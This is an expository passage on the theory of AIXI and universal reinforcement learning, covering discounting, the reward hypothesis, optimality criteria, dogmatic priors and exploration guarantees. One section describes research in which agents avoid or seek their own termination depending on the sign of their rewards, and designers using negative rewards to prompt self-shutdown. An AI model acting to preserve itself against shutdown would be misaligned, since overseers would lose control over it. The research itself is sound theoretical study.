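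An agent whose last cycle is fixed at 100 collects a reward of 0.99 in cycle 100. A geometric agent with $\gamma = 0.95$ collects 0.8 in cycle 5. A near-harmonic agent collects only 0.5, in cycle 2, because it discounts steeply in the early cycles.

Letting the window grow does not solve this problem. If the agent in cycle $k$ looks ahead to cycle $k^2$, the best time to collect the reward is always the end of the window, which moves later with every cycle. In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, Hutter warns that such a horizon can lead to very poor performance.

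The fault is **time inconsistency**, meaning that the agent changes its plan although nothing unexpected has happened. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) attributes it to bad planning, in which the agent wrongly predicts its own later actions. Chess programs that search to a fixed depth also use a moving window, but Lattimore and Hutter report in *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) that it seems to cause them serious trouble only rarely, presumably because few games have rewards like those of the prize.

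Lattimore and Hutter also determined exactly which weights are consistent. Let $d_t^{(k)}$ be the weight that the agent in cycle $k$ gives to the reward in cycle $t$. The agent never changes its plans, in any environment, if and only if for every $k$ there is a number $\alpha_k$ such that

$$d_t^{(k)} = \alpha_k\, d_t^{(1)} \quad \text{for all } t \ge k$$

All the weights may shrink or grow together as the agent ages, but the ratio between the weights of any two future cycles has to stay the same. If that ratio changes, the agent's preference between some pair of rewards, one in each cycle, will reverse.

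Many people prefer \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30 days, but thirty days later would rather have \$100 at once than \$110 the next day. Hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward delayed by $t$ days by $1 + \kappa t$, reproduces this reversal. With $\kappa = 0.2$ per day, the \$110 is initially worth 15.3 and the \$100 is worth 14.3, but thirty days later they are worth 91.7 and 100. Geometric discounting by a factor of 0.95 per day always favours the \$110, because the ratio of the two values stays at 104.5 to 100 however far away the sums are.

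Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that geometric discounting is the only consistent kind whose weights depend solely on the delay. The ratio between the weights of tomorrow and the day after must stay the same once those days have become today and tomorrow, so the weights have to fall by the same factor at every step. Near-harmonic weights can be consistent without being geometric because they depend on the date. The agent values a reward in cycle 1,001 at 0.998 times the same reward in cycle 1,000, whether it makes the comparison in cycle 1 or in cycle 1,000.

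Experiments with simple planning agents agree with the theory. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) added general discounting to Aslanides's demonstration software. An agent with hyperbolic discounting procrastinated. Under power discounting, which includes weights such as $1/t^2$, the growing horizon affected when an agent went for distant rewards.

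Lattimore and Hutter prove that the value an agent loses by changing its plans is at most the sum of the differences between successive sets of weights. The agent therefore loses little value from small inconsistencies, such as those caused by rounding errors or by cutting off consistent weights at a sufficient depth.

An agent that knows its weights will change can treat its future selves as opponents in a game. Suppose that in cycle 1 its weights for cycles 1, 2 and 3 are 2, 1 and 2. It can take a reward of 4 now, worth 8, or take 1 now and choose later between two options. It could then take either 3 in cycle 2, or 1 in cycle 2 and 3 in cycle 3. By its present weights, the plans that start with 1 now are worth 5 and 9 respectively. A naive agent takes 1 now, intending to follow the plan worth 9. But in cycle 2 its weights for cycles 2 and 3 will be 3 and 1, so it will prefer the immediate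 3 and end up with the plan worth 5. An agent that foresees this change takes the reward of 4 in cycle 1 instead.

This method does not always give a unique answer. In the prize example, the selves with two-cycle windows could settle on collecting in even cycles or in odd ones, and the rewards would differ. Lattimore and Hutter see this as another reason to use consistent weights.

### The immortal agent that never takes its holiday

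A simpler idea is to count all rewards equally and let $m$ grow without limit. Hutter shows how this can go wrong with an agent that earns $l$ days of holiday by working $\sqrt{l}$ days in a row. A day of work pays 0 and a day of holiday pays 1. If the agent lives for 110 days, its best plan is to work the first 10 and take the other 100 off. Repeatedly working two days and then taking four off would earn only 72.

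With a lifetime of 10,100 days, the agent should work for the first 100. The longer it lives, the later the holiday should begin. In the limit of an infinite lifetime, the agent works forever and its total reward is zero, the worst possible result. Hutter expects AIXI to learn the rule and then make the same mistake. He adds that AIXI's uncertainty is not the cause, since the informed agent fails in the same way.

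Maximising the average reward over an infinite life is no better, because no finite stretch of rewards at the start affects the average. An agent could waste its first billion cycles without lowering it. The average may also not exist. If rewards of 1 and 0 come in runs that double in length (one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on), the running average swings between about one third and two thirds forever.

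The choice matters less when the long-run average reward and the long-run discounted value (rescaled so that the weights sum to 1) both converge. Hutter proved in 2006 that they then have the same limit, in every environment and for any weights that never increase and have a finite sum. He had earlier left open whether the horizon is a minor matter, as long as it is very large and simple to describe (he suggested $2^{2^{16}}$ cycles), or a central problem for any system that plans.

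One can also drop the weights and restrict the environments. *Universal Intelligence* considers only environments whose total reward is bounded, so the sum is finite without discounting. Any preference for early rewards is then built into the environment, which gives smaller rewards later. But the prize of $1 - 1/t$ meets this condition, since its total reward never exceeds 1, and it still has no best policy, because collecting it one cycle later is always better and never collecting it is worst of all.

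### Can a sum of rewards express any goal?

Richard Sutton's **reward hypothesis** holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) identifies the conditions a goal must satisfy for this to be true.

They represent a goal as a set of preferences between probability distributions over finite histories. The first four conditions are von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. These are completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity, which here means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. Preferences that satisfy these axioms determine a utility $u(h)$ for every history $h$. One can then define the reward for a cycle as the change in utility that it brings:

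$$r = u(hae) - u(h)$$

Over a lifetime, the intermediate terms cancel, so the rewards add up to the utility of the complete history minus the utility of the empty history.

Such a reward may depend on the whole past. Most reinforcement learning uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest cycle, and this requires a fifth axiom, **temporal γ-indifference**. Take two possible histories and add the same cycle $c$ at the beginning of each. The strength of the preference between them must then change by a factor $\gamma(c)$ between 0 and 1, which depends only on $c$. Bowling and colleagues prove that all five axioms hold if and only if there are rewards and discount factors such that

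$$u(c\,h) = r(c) + \gamma(c)\,u(h)$$

and the preferences always favour higher expected utility.

Under the fifth axiom, adding a first cycle may weaken a preference but not reverse it. Lattimore and Hutter give an example that violates this axiom, a diner who prefers pizza to pasta but dislikes eating the same thing twice in a row. Suppose pizza is worth 1, pasta is worth 0.8, and repeating a meal subtracts 0.5. The diner prefers pizza as a single meal, but prefers pasta after an evening of pizza. Rewards can represent these preferences if they are allowed to depend on history. Pizza followed by pasta has a utility of 1.8, which splits into rewards of 1 and 0.8, while pizza twice has a utility of 1.5, which splits into 1 and 0.5.

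*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that there are tasks that no Markov reward can express, and gives efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward when one exists. One such inexpressible task has two states and two actions, and the designer accepts any policy that takes different actions in the two states. A Markov reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal makes both actions optimal in each state, so taking the same action in both states is also optimal.

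AIXI can handle these cases, because its environments may base the reward on everything that has happened. But the first four axioms still apply to it, and some goals violate them. For example, a taxi might have to earn as much as possible while keeping its expected safety score at zero or above. Plan A earns 5 with a score of 0, and plan B earns 10 with a score of −1, so only A is allowed. If a fair coin flip decides between each plan and a third that earns 0 and scores 2, the mixture with A earns 2.5 on average and the mixture with B earns 5. Both mixtures are allowed, so the one with B is better. This reversal violates independence, so no reward function, however complicated, can express the goal. Bowling and colleagues show that constraints like this can violate continuity too. Completeness is also open to doubt, because someone may have no preference between justice and mercy without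 being indifferent.

The result also depends on how preferences between histories become preferences between policies. Bowling and colleagues count one policy as at least as good as another if its histories are at least as good at every length beyond some point. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) points out that the preference may therefore switch back and forth for a long time before it settles, and calls for a full exploration of alternative assumptions.

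### Utilities over whole histories

The recursion does not need rewards at all. If a utility $u(h)$ is given for every complete history of $m$ cycles, the calculation can start from these utilities instead of from zero:

$$V^*_\mu(h) = u(h) \ \text{ after cycle } m, \qquad V^*_\mu(ha) = \sum_e \mu(e \mid ha)\,V^*_\mu(hae), \qquad V^*_\mu(h) = \max_a V^*_\mu(ha)$$

The proof that working backwards finds the best policy still holds, because it requires only that the agent can choose a separate action after each percept.

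*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives axioms under which preferences over full histories have a recursive form, even without ordinary expected utility. One axiom requires preferences to be continuous over entire life paths. Another requires the decision maker to agree with their future self once the next state is known. These preferences can reflect habits, where consuming more today can change how much someone enjoys the same consumption tomorrow.

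In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Cole Wyeth and Hutter extend AIXI to agents that maximise the expectation of a utility function over histories under the universal mixture. The agent's percepts need not contain rewards. One motive is to let people specify what the agent values, since an agent that maximises an external signal may try to control that signal. The framework also covers agents that value surprising observations for their own sake.

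When there is no last cycle, some utility functions have no best policy. Wyeth and Hutter require the utility to be **continuous**, which means that the gap between the highest and lowest utility still possible must shrink to zero as more of the history becomes known. A discounted sum of rewards is continuous if the rewards are bounded and the discount weights have a finite sum, because the rewards after cycle $n$ can then change the total only slightly when $n$ is large.

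The prize shows why the condition is needed. However long the agent has waited, it could still earn almost 1 or nothing, so the gap between the possible utilities never closes. Continuity guarantees that a best policy exists. In any sequence of policies whose values approach the highest possible level, infinitely many agree on the first cycle, because there are finitely many actions and percepts. Infinitely many of those also agree on the second cycle, and so on, which defines a limiting policy. If the utility is continuous, the value of the limiting policy is the limit of the values, so it is a best policy. For the prize, the policies "collect in cycle $t$" have values that approach 1, but their limit is to wait forever, which is worth 0.

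### Missing probability as death

A utility over histories has to say something about histories that break off. AIXI's mixture includes programs that fall silent, so the probabilities of the next percept may sum to less than one. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies, in the sense that it receives no more percepts and takes no more actions. (Physical damage to the machine that runs the agent is a different matter.)

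They prove that every policy has the same value as it would in an environment with no missing probability, where death leads to a permanent state with a reward of zero. So the agent treats death as worth zero, although no one chose that number.

Whether a reward of zero is good or bad depends on the other rewards. Suppose an informed agent with ten cycles left can earn 0.6 per cycle or take an action that certainly ends its life. Staying alive is worth 6 and dying is worth 0. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes staying alive worth −4 but leaves dying at 0, so the agent chooses to die. Adding a constant to every reward normally doesn't affect an agent's choices, but here it changes only the rewards for cycles in which the agent is alive. Martin and colleagues prove in general that the informed agent avoids certain death if rewards are never negative and some action has positive value, and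 that it seeks certain death if rewards are always negative.

They suggest that designers might use negative rewards as a safeguard, leading an agent to shut itself down once it becomes capable enough to do so. They concede that such an agent would itself be a safety risk.

AIXI has to estimate its risk of death, and its estimate falls the longer it survives, even if the true risk is constant. Suppose the true environment kills the agent with probability 0.1 in each cycle, and a rival hypothesis gives death probability zero and scales up the probabilities of all other outcomes in proportion. Each cycle that the agent survives multiplies the weight of the true hypothesis, relative to its rival, by 0.9. Only the agent's death could count in favour of the true hypothesis, and the agent cannot learn from that. If the two hypotheses start with equal weights, after 50 cycles the true one has about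 half a per cent of the rival's weight.

This affects only the risks the agent has taken. An agent that never jumps off a cliff gets no evidence about jumping, so it may go on believing that a jump would kill it.

### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. A hypothesis whose program stops producing output may just make no further predictions. On this reading, the agent does not know how to distribute the missing probability among the possible continuations, and every way of distributing it is allowed.

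The agent then needs a rule for choosing under many probability distributions at once. Wyeth and Hutter examine the **Choquet integral**, which for utilities that are never negative is

$$\int_0^\infty \nu(u \ge b)\,db$$

Here $\nu(u \ge b)$ is the probability guaranteed to fall on utilities of at least $b$, however the missing probability is distributed. Suppose the agent's hypotheses give a probability of 0.5 to a utility of 1 and 0.3 to a utility of 0.4, and the remaining 0.2 is missing. If the lowest possible utility is 0, the integral is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.62, which is the expected utility when all the missing probability goes to the worst outcome. If it all went to the best outcome, with a utility of 1, the expected utility would be 0.82. In general, the Choquet integral is the lowest expected utility among all the allowed distributions.

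For ordinary discounted rewards, the integral often equals the usual value. If no reward is negative and zero is a possible reward, the worst continuation after the predictions stop is an endless series of zero rewards, which has a value of zero, the same as death.

The two readings come apart in an environment that Wyeth and Hutter call "perilous". Action 1 gives a reward of 1 and is safe. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but with probability 1/2 the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The weight of cycle $t$ is $2^{-t}$. Always choosing action 1 is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. If the agent always chooses action 2, the reward of cycle $t$ arrives with probability $2^{-t}$, so the policy is worth

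$$2 \times \left(\tfrac14 + \tfrac1{16} + \tfrac1{64} + \ldots\right) = \tfrac23$$

An agent that equates missing probability with death therefore plays safe.

Zero is not a possible reward in this environment, so the Choquet value of action 2 is higher. The worst continuation now pays 1 per cycle, and always choosing action 2 has a value $V$ that satisfies

$$V = \tfrac12\left(\tfrac12 \times 2 + \tfrac12 V\right) + \tfrac12 \times 1$$

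The first term covers the case where the reward arrives, and the second covers the case where the predictions stop. The solution, $V = 4/3$, exceeds 1, so this agent chooses action 2 despite its pessimism.

If we subtract 1 from every reward, action 1 gives a reward of 0 and action 2 gives 1. On the death reading, always choosing action 2 then has value 1/3 and always choosing action 1 has value 0, so the agent switches to action 2. The Choquet values also become 1/3 and 0, but each has fallen by exactly 1, so the choice based on them stays the same. When the missing probability is treated as ignorance, the agent's choice no longer depends on the sign of the rewards, but it does depend on which rewards count as possible.

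Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst, and mention rescaling the probabilities as an alternative. The death reading also lets a designer assign utilities to histories that end early, including some assignments that no Choquet integral can reproduce.

The Choquet integral has an advantage in computability. If a program can approximate both a continuous, non-negative utility function and the probabilities from below, it can also approximate the Choquet value from below. As the search finds more programs, missing probability turns into predictions, and the worst case can only improve. On the death reading with negative rewards, the estimate can fall, because a newly found program may predict a loss where the agent had assumed a reward of zero. This advantage does not directly make it easier to approximate AIXI's actions, because the existing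 method only requires values that are limit computable.

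## In what sense is the resulting agent optimal?

In 2003, Hutter stated the main claim of the theory as an expectation, that AIXI would turn out to be universally optimal. It should learn any task that an agent can learn, and no other agent should learn significantly faster. He had no proof, and he saw finding an exact version of the claim as part of the work. There are at least five candidates:

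- Under AIXI's own prior, no agent has a higher expected reward.
- No agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one.
- In the long run, AIXI does as well as the informed agent.
- The number of mistakes AIXI makes has a finite bound that depends on the complexity of the environment.
- AIXI has the highest possible score on a measure of intelligence that Hutter developed with Shane Legg.

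AIXI is optimal under its own prior by definition, because it is the agent that maximises expected reward under the mixture $\xi$. An agent whose mixture contains only two absurd environments is optimal in the same sense. This kind of optimality does not guarantee that an agent will do well in $\mu$, the environment it actually faces.

### Pareto optimality

A policy is **Pareto optimal** if no other policy has at least the same value in every environment and a higher value in at least one. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* gives a short proof that AIXI's policy $\pi^*$ has this property. Suppose another policy had at least the same value as $\pi^*$ in every environment and a higher value in one. Every environment has a positive weight, so that policy's weighted average value would also be higher. By linearity, this average is the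 policy's value under $\xi$, which contradicts the fact that $\pi^*$ maximizes value under $\xi$.

By the same argument, a rival that loses $\Delta$ in a single environment $\nu$ can gain at most $\Delta\,w_\nu / w_{\nu'}$ in another environment $\nu'$. Under the universal prior, a loss of 0.01 in one environment allows a gain of up to 0.32 in an environment whose shortest program is five bits longer. A rival may therefore do much better than AIXI in complex environments while doing only slightly worse in simple ones.

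When there are few environments, Pareto optimality rules out some policies. In the earlier example with a risky and a safe action, playing safe and then risky earned 1.6 in A and 0.6 in B. Trying the risky action first and then reacting earned 2 in A and 0.6 in B, so playing safe and then risky is not Pareto optimal. Suppose a third environment, C, gives a reward of 1 in the second cycle to an agent that began with the safe action, and nothing to any other agent. Playing safe and then risky is then Pareto optimal, because starting with the risky action earns less in C.

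Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. If a rival seems superior to a policy $\pi$, there must be some history $h$ after which the two choose different actions. Consider an environment that returns the percepts in $h$ whatever the agent does, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent's next action is the one $\pi$ prescribes, and 0 forever otherwise. The rival does worse than $\pi$ in this environment. The environment is computable even if $\pi$ is not, because its program needs to contain only one finite history and one action. The result holds even for a policy that repeats one action forever, so Pareto optimality does not distinguish AIXI from any other agent.

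### Why the prediction bounds do not carry over

Solomonoff's predictor makes a limited number of serious mistakes, and the limit is the complexity of the sequence. Hutter uses two examples to explain why an acting agent cannot have a similar guarantee.

In his heaven-and-hell example, the first action determines every later reward. In one environment, action 1 leads to heaven, where every reward is 1, and action 0 leads to hell, where every reward is 0. In the other, the actions are swapped. An agent that knows which environment it is in earns $m$ over $m$ cycles. An agent that doesn't know must choose without evidence, and whichever action it chooses, it earns nothing in one of the two environments. If it tosses a coin, its expected total is $m/2$ in both. However long it lives and however it reasons, no agent can do well in both environments.

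Both environments have very short programs, so a bound that depends only on complexity would be small, but the possible loss grows with $m$. A predictor that gets the first bit wrong loses only that bit, because its prediction does not affect the rest of the sequence.

In Hutter's other example, no mistake is irreversible. One of $N$ possible actions always gives a reward of 1, and the rest always give 0. The agent has no information about which action is right, so it has to try them one by one, and for any order of trying there is an environment in which the right action comes last. Describing the right action takes about $\log_2 N$ bits, so the agent may make about $2^{K(\mu)}$ errors. With 20 bits, that is about a million errors, whereas a predictor makes at most 20 serious mistakes on a sequence with a 20-bit program. The predictor does better because it sees the correct bit after every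 guess, while the agent learns from a failed action only that this action is wrong.

A bound of $2^{K(\mu)}$ is useless at the start, but Hutter points out that it can become useful once the agent has received information about the environment in some other form. If the agent learns 15 of the 20 bits from a manual, only 32 actions are left to try.

These examples concern what any agent could achieve. AIXI also has a difficulty of its own, which comes from the way it learns. Hutter proved that its predictions converge to the true probabilities, but only for the actions it actually takes. As a result, AIXI learns the correct value of its own policy:

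$$V^{\pi^*}_\xi(h) - V^{\pi^*}_\mu(h) \to 0$$

To choose well, however, the agent must compare its action with the alternatives, and it may stay wrong about those forever, like the agent that always played safe. With a limited horizon, AIXI's choices would approach those of the informed agent if its errors about untried actions were at most a constant multiple of its errors about the actions it takes. Hutter concedes that some relevant environments do not meet this condition.

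### Where the Bayesian agent succeeds

A policy is **self-optimizing** for a class of environments if its average reward per cycle approaches that of the informed agent in every environment in the class. No such policy exists for heaven and hell. Hutter's main positive result, from 2002, is a proof that if a class has a self-optimizing policy, the policy that is best for the mixture is also self-optimizing.

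Let $\pi$ be the policy that succeeds throughout the class, and $\pi^*$ the best policy for the mixture. Then

$$w_\mu\bigl(V^*_\mu - V^{\pi^*}_\mu\bigr) \;\le\; \sum_\nu w_\nu\bigl(V^*_\nu - V^{\pi^*}_\nu\bigr) \;\le\; \sum_\nu w_\nu\bigl(V^*_\nu - V^{\pi}_\nu\bigr)$$

The first inequality holds because the left side is one term of the sum in the middle, and none of the terms is negative. The second holds because no policy has a higher weighted average value than $\pi^*$. If the shortfall of $\pi$ per cycle tends to zero in every environment, then the sum on the right also tends to zero, and so does the shortfall of $\pi^*$ in the true environment.

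The weight of the true environment affects how soon the guarantee becomes useful. If there are a hundred equally likely environments and $\pi$ falls short by 0.001 per cycle in each, $\pi^*$ may fall short by up to 0.1 per cycle in the true one.

The theorem covers bandit problems, classification tasks, repeated games and ergodic Markov decision processes, in which an agent can get from any state to any other and so can recover from every mistake. If the agent discounts future rewards, its effective horizon must also grow without limit. In each case, the mixture contains only environments of that one kind. AIXI's mixture contains all computable environments, including heaven and hell, so the theorem does not apply to AIXI.

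Hutter argues that nobody can blame a mixture agent for failing at tasks that no policy can solve. This is fair, but AIXI can also fail at easy tasks, because it may believe it is in one of the hard environments.

### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter proved that this can happen. They assume that all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and they divide every value by the total weight of the remaining cycles so that values also lie between 0 and 1. Their theorem applies to any computable policy $\pi$, however bad, and any small number $\varepsilon$.

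Define an environment $\nu_\pi$ that behaves exactly like the universal mixture $\xi$ for as long as the agent follows $\pi$. As soon as the agent takes any other action, $\nu_\pi$ gives it a reward of 0 in that cycle and in every later one. The **dogmatic prior** gives this environment a large weight:

$$\xi' = \tfrac12\,\nu_\pi + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

The mixture $\xi'$ is still universal, because every environment that had a positive weight in $\xi$ also has one in $\xi'$, and some universal machine yields these weights.

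While the agent follows $\pi$, the two components of the mixture predict the same percepts with the same probabilities. No percept can therefore shift any weight between them, and $\nu_\pi$ keeps a posterior weight of $1/(1+\varepsilon)$. Continuing with $\pi$ after a history $h$ is worth $V^\pi_\xi(h)$ in both components. Disobeying is worth nothing in $\nu_\pi$ and at most 1 in $\xi$, so its value under the mixture is at most

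$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon} < \varepsilon$$

AIXI therefore follows $\pi$ as long as the expected value of doing so is above $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent is 99 per cent sure that deviating from $\pi$ leads to hell, so it follows $\pi$ whenever the expected value is above one per cent of the maximum. This belief may be completely false, but the agent could get evidence against it only by deviating.

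Suppose, for instance, that an agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and that $\pi$ gets only every third bit right. Under the prior for this $\pi$, AIXI earns an average of 1/3, less than it would by guessing at random. In a bandit problem, AIXI can stay forever with any arm that gives some reward. An agent that looks only one cycle ahead, however, succeeds at predicting bits, because once it has learned that the next guess of $\pi$ will be wrong, it loses nothing by deviating from $\pi$.

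Leike and Hutter also show that for every computable policy $\pi$ there is a universal prior under which AIXI's value differs from that of $\pi$ by less than $\varepsilon$ in every environment, computable or not. Because of discounting, rewards after some cycle $k$ contribute almost nothing to the value. There are only finitely many histories up to that cycle, so the prior can be chosen to make the expected value of deviating from $\pi$ lower than the value of following it after each of them. AIXI then copies $\pi$ for the first $k$ cycles, and its later actions barely change its value. If the agent has a finite lifetime, the construction works for every policy, including uncomputable ones.

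If AIXI has a finite lifetime of $m$ cycles, another universal prior makes it indifferent between all policies. For an agent with two actions, Leike and Hutter use a machine whose programs all begin with $m$ arbitrary bits, one for each cycle. The machine swaps the two actions in every cycle whose bit is 1, so every sequence of actions has the same consequences when averaged over all settings of these bits. This machine is unnatural because all its programs are longer than $m$ bits.

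The machine behind the dogmatic prior is harder to dismiss because, with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it can simulate the ordinary machine with only seven extra bits of program. A difference of seven bits allows a predictor at most seven more serious mistakes on a computable sequence, but it can make AIXI follow an arbitrary policy for life. A predictor's bad prior loses its influence because the data don't depend on it, whereas AIXI's prior affects its actions and therefore which data it sees.

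### The intelligence measure

Legg and Hutter defined intelligence in 2007 as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their score for a policy is the average of its values in all computable environments, with more weight on the simpler ones:

$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\,V^\pi_\nu = V^\pi_\xi$$

The second equality follows from the linearity of value. AIXI gets the top score because that score is what AIXI maximises, so this claim restates the claim about AIXI's own prior. It can be informative only if there is a reason to use these particular weights.

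The dogmatic prior shows how much an agent's score depends on the weights given to environments. If the score uses one universal machine and AIXI another, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest that any policy can get. The score can also be changed while AIXI stays the same. Suppose the score gives a weight of 0.999 to an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to hell and every other first action leads to heaven, and gives the remaining 0.001 to the ordinary universal mixture. AIXI then gets at most 0.001, while any agent that starts with a different action gets at least 0.999. Under some universal priors, doing nothing gets almost the highest score.

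Leike and Hutter conclude that every remaining optimality result for AIXI is either trivial or subjective, and that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of machine. Genewein and colleagues still base their informal definitions of human-level AI and superintelligence on the score, with AIXI as the upper limit. They acknowledge that the choice of machine may matter in practice, and suggest that training a predictor on as much data from interesting sources as possible may remedy this.

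### Judging the agent from where it stands

The informed agent is a harsh standard because it never makes the mistakes that other agents have to learn from. Hutter had proposed a milder standard, which compares AIXI's choice in each cycle with the choice the informed agent would make after the same history. Taking the wrong action in the heaven-and-hell example then counts as a single mistake, because no agent could do better once in hell.

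Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, gave this idea an exact form. A policy $\pi$ is **strongly asymptotically optimal** if in every environment $\mu$ of the class

$$V^*_\mu(h) - V^\pi_\mu(h) \to 0$$

as the agent's history $h$ grows. It is **weakly asymptotically optimal** if the average of this difference over all cycles so far tends to zero. A weakly optimal agent may go on making bad mistakes forever, provided they take up a vanishing share of its time.

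Hutter conjectured that AIXI meets the weak standard, but the computer scientist Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010. As Lattimore and Hutter explain, Orseau showed that AIXI eventually stops exploring, and that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. This surprised researchers who had assumed that Bayesian agents balance exploring and exploiting in a principled way.

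*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example in which an agent can either receive 1/2 or pull a lever in each cycle. The lever either pays 0 until some unknown cycle and 1 from then on, or always pays 0. The agent's prior assigns probability 1/2 to the lever never paying 1, 1/4 to it paying 1 from the start, and 1/4 to all later starting times together. With a discount factor of 0.9, pulling the lever once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875, so the agent should explore.

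Now suppose the agent pulls the lever after a hundred cycles and gets nothing. The probability that the lever never works is now 102/103. With one more pull, the agent would give up a reward of 1/2 for a chance of less than one in a hundred that the lever works, and the value of that pull is at most about 0.455. If the lever starts to work in cycle 1,000, the agent won't find out, and it will receive half the reward it could have for the rest of its life, even though its prior gave the true environment a positive weight and it made no error in its calculations.

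No deterministic agent can fully avoid this problem. Lattimore and Hutter consider an environment where "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0. A strongly optimal agent must at some point stop playing long runs of "down", since each one loses a fixed share of the value. But another environment may be identical except that a long run of "down" after that point leads to a reward of 1 forever. The agent never makes that run, so it never discovers the difference, and from then on its value stays at least 1/4 below the best possible.

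A computable deterministic agent cannot even be weakly optimal, because a program can compute the agent's next action and reward every action except that one. With the near-harmonic weights $1/(t(t+1))$, no deterministic agent is weakly optimal, computable or not. The horizon then grows in proportion to the agent's age, and so do the bursts of exploration it would need.

### Adding exploration

For geometric discounting, Lattimore and Hutter constructed a weakly optimal agent, though not a computable one. It resembles AIXI but explores more. Lattimore's later agent BayesExp extends this result to environments that involve chance. Whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold amount, it stops pursuing reward for one effective horizon and takes the actions from which it expects to learn the most. The threshold falls over time, but there is only a finite amount to learn, so these exploration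 phases become rarer.

In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) obtained a guarantee with a simpler rule, Thompson sampling. Their agent draws an environment at random, follows the best policy for it for a whole effective horizon, and then draws again. The true environment never loses all its weight, so the agent keeps drawing it and learns what happens under its best policy. If another policy would do better in some false environment, the agent will eventually draw that environment and try the policy. Under the dogmatic prior with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, about one draw in a hundred would be an environment other than $\nu_\pi$, so the agent would eventually disobey and discover that nothing terrible happens.

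The expected difference between the best value and this agent's value provably tends to zero in every environment of the class, whatever positive weights the prior assigns. However, the agent is not strongly optimal. After drawing a false environment, it follows the wrong policy for a whole stretch. These stretches become less frequent, but in some environments they never stop occurring, and each one reduces the agent's value by a fixed amount.

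Under further assumptions, the agent's average reward also approaches the best possible. The **regret** of a policy after $m$ cycles is how much less expected reward it earns than the best policy for those cycles. In heaven and hell, regret can grow in proportion to $m$. Leike and colleagues rule this out by requiring environments to be recoverable. Suppose one agent behaves as badly as possible up to cycle $t$ and then switches to the best policy, while another follows the best policy from the start. In a recoverable environment, the difference between their expected future rewards after cycle $t$ vanishes as $t$ grows. If the discounting is also well behaved, regret per cycle tends to zero.

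The converse does not hold. An agent that pulls an arm that gives no reward in cycles 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and in every other cycle pulls an arm that always gives a reward of 1, misses only 20 units of reward in its first million cycles. With geometric discounting, however, it falls short of the optimal value by the same amount each time it pulls the worse arm, so it is not asymptotically optimal.

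Extra exploration can reduce total reward. Leike and colleagues describe a bandit problem in which arm 1 gives a reward of $1-\varepsilon$, one of $n$ other arms gives 1, and the rest give nothing. With $n = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a Bayesian agent stays with arm 1 and over 100 cycles loses a total of 1 compared with always choosing the best arm. The Thompson sampling agent tries the other arms until it finds the best one, which takes about 50 attempts on average, and so loses about 50.

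How much expected reward the Thompson sampling agent loses relative to AIXI depends on the prior. AIXI's mixture $\xi$ is a member of its own class of environments, so a designer can give $\xi$ a weight close to 1. The Thompson sampling agent then acts like AIXI most of the time and has almost the same expected reward under the prior, while keeping its long-run guarantee.

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments (2019)* goes further with an agent called Inq, which explores at random and is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn. Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments if its horizon is bounded, as it is under geometric discounting. The impossibility proof covers only deterministic policies, so it does not apply to Inq. It is an open question whether any agent with an unbounded horizon can do the same.

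### The danger of trying everything

All these guarantees compare the agent with the best it could do from its present situation. An agent whose own actions have trapped it where every action is equally bad therefore meets the standard perfectly. Lattimore and Hutter regard this as an unavoidable consequence of learning in environments where some mistakes are permanent.

Cohen and colleagues proved that the standard also leads agents into such traps. Suppose an agent keeps returning to some recognisable situation, has tried a certain course of action there $n-1$ times, and never tries it again. There is a computable environment that is identical to the true one up to the $n$th attempt and gives the maximum reward forever afterwards. In that environment, the agent would miss the maximum reward forever, so it would not be asymptotically optimal. A strongly optimal agent must therefore try every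 computable course of action infinitely often in every situation that keeps recurring.

If a course of action destroys the agent with probability 0.01 each time, the chance of surviving a thousand attempts is about one in 23,000, and the chance of surviving infinitely many is zero. The theorem is that, with probability 1, the agent is either destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call an agent that has lost this ability "incapacitated", because a real-world agent that could find no way to destroy itself would have lost most of its abilities. A slightly weaker version holds for weakly optimal agents.

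The proof assumes that the true environment does not offer near-maximal rewards forever. Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq try everything even without this assumption. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from a great enough height. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, though it bothered him that he might be missing out, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump.

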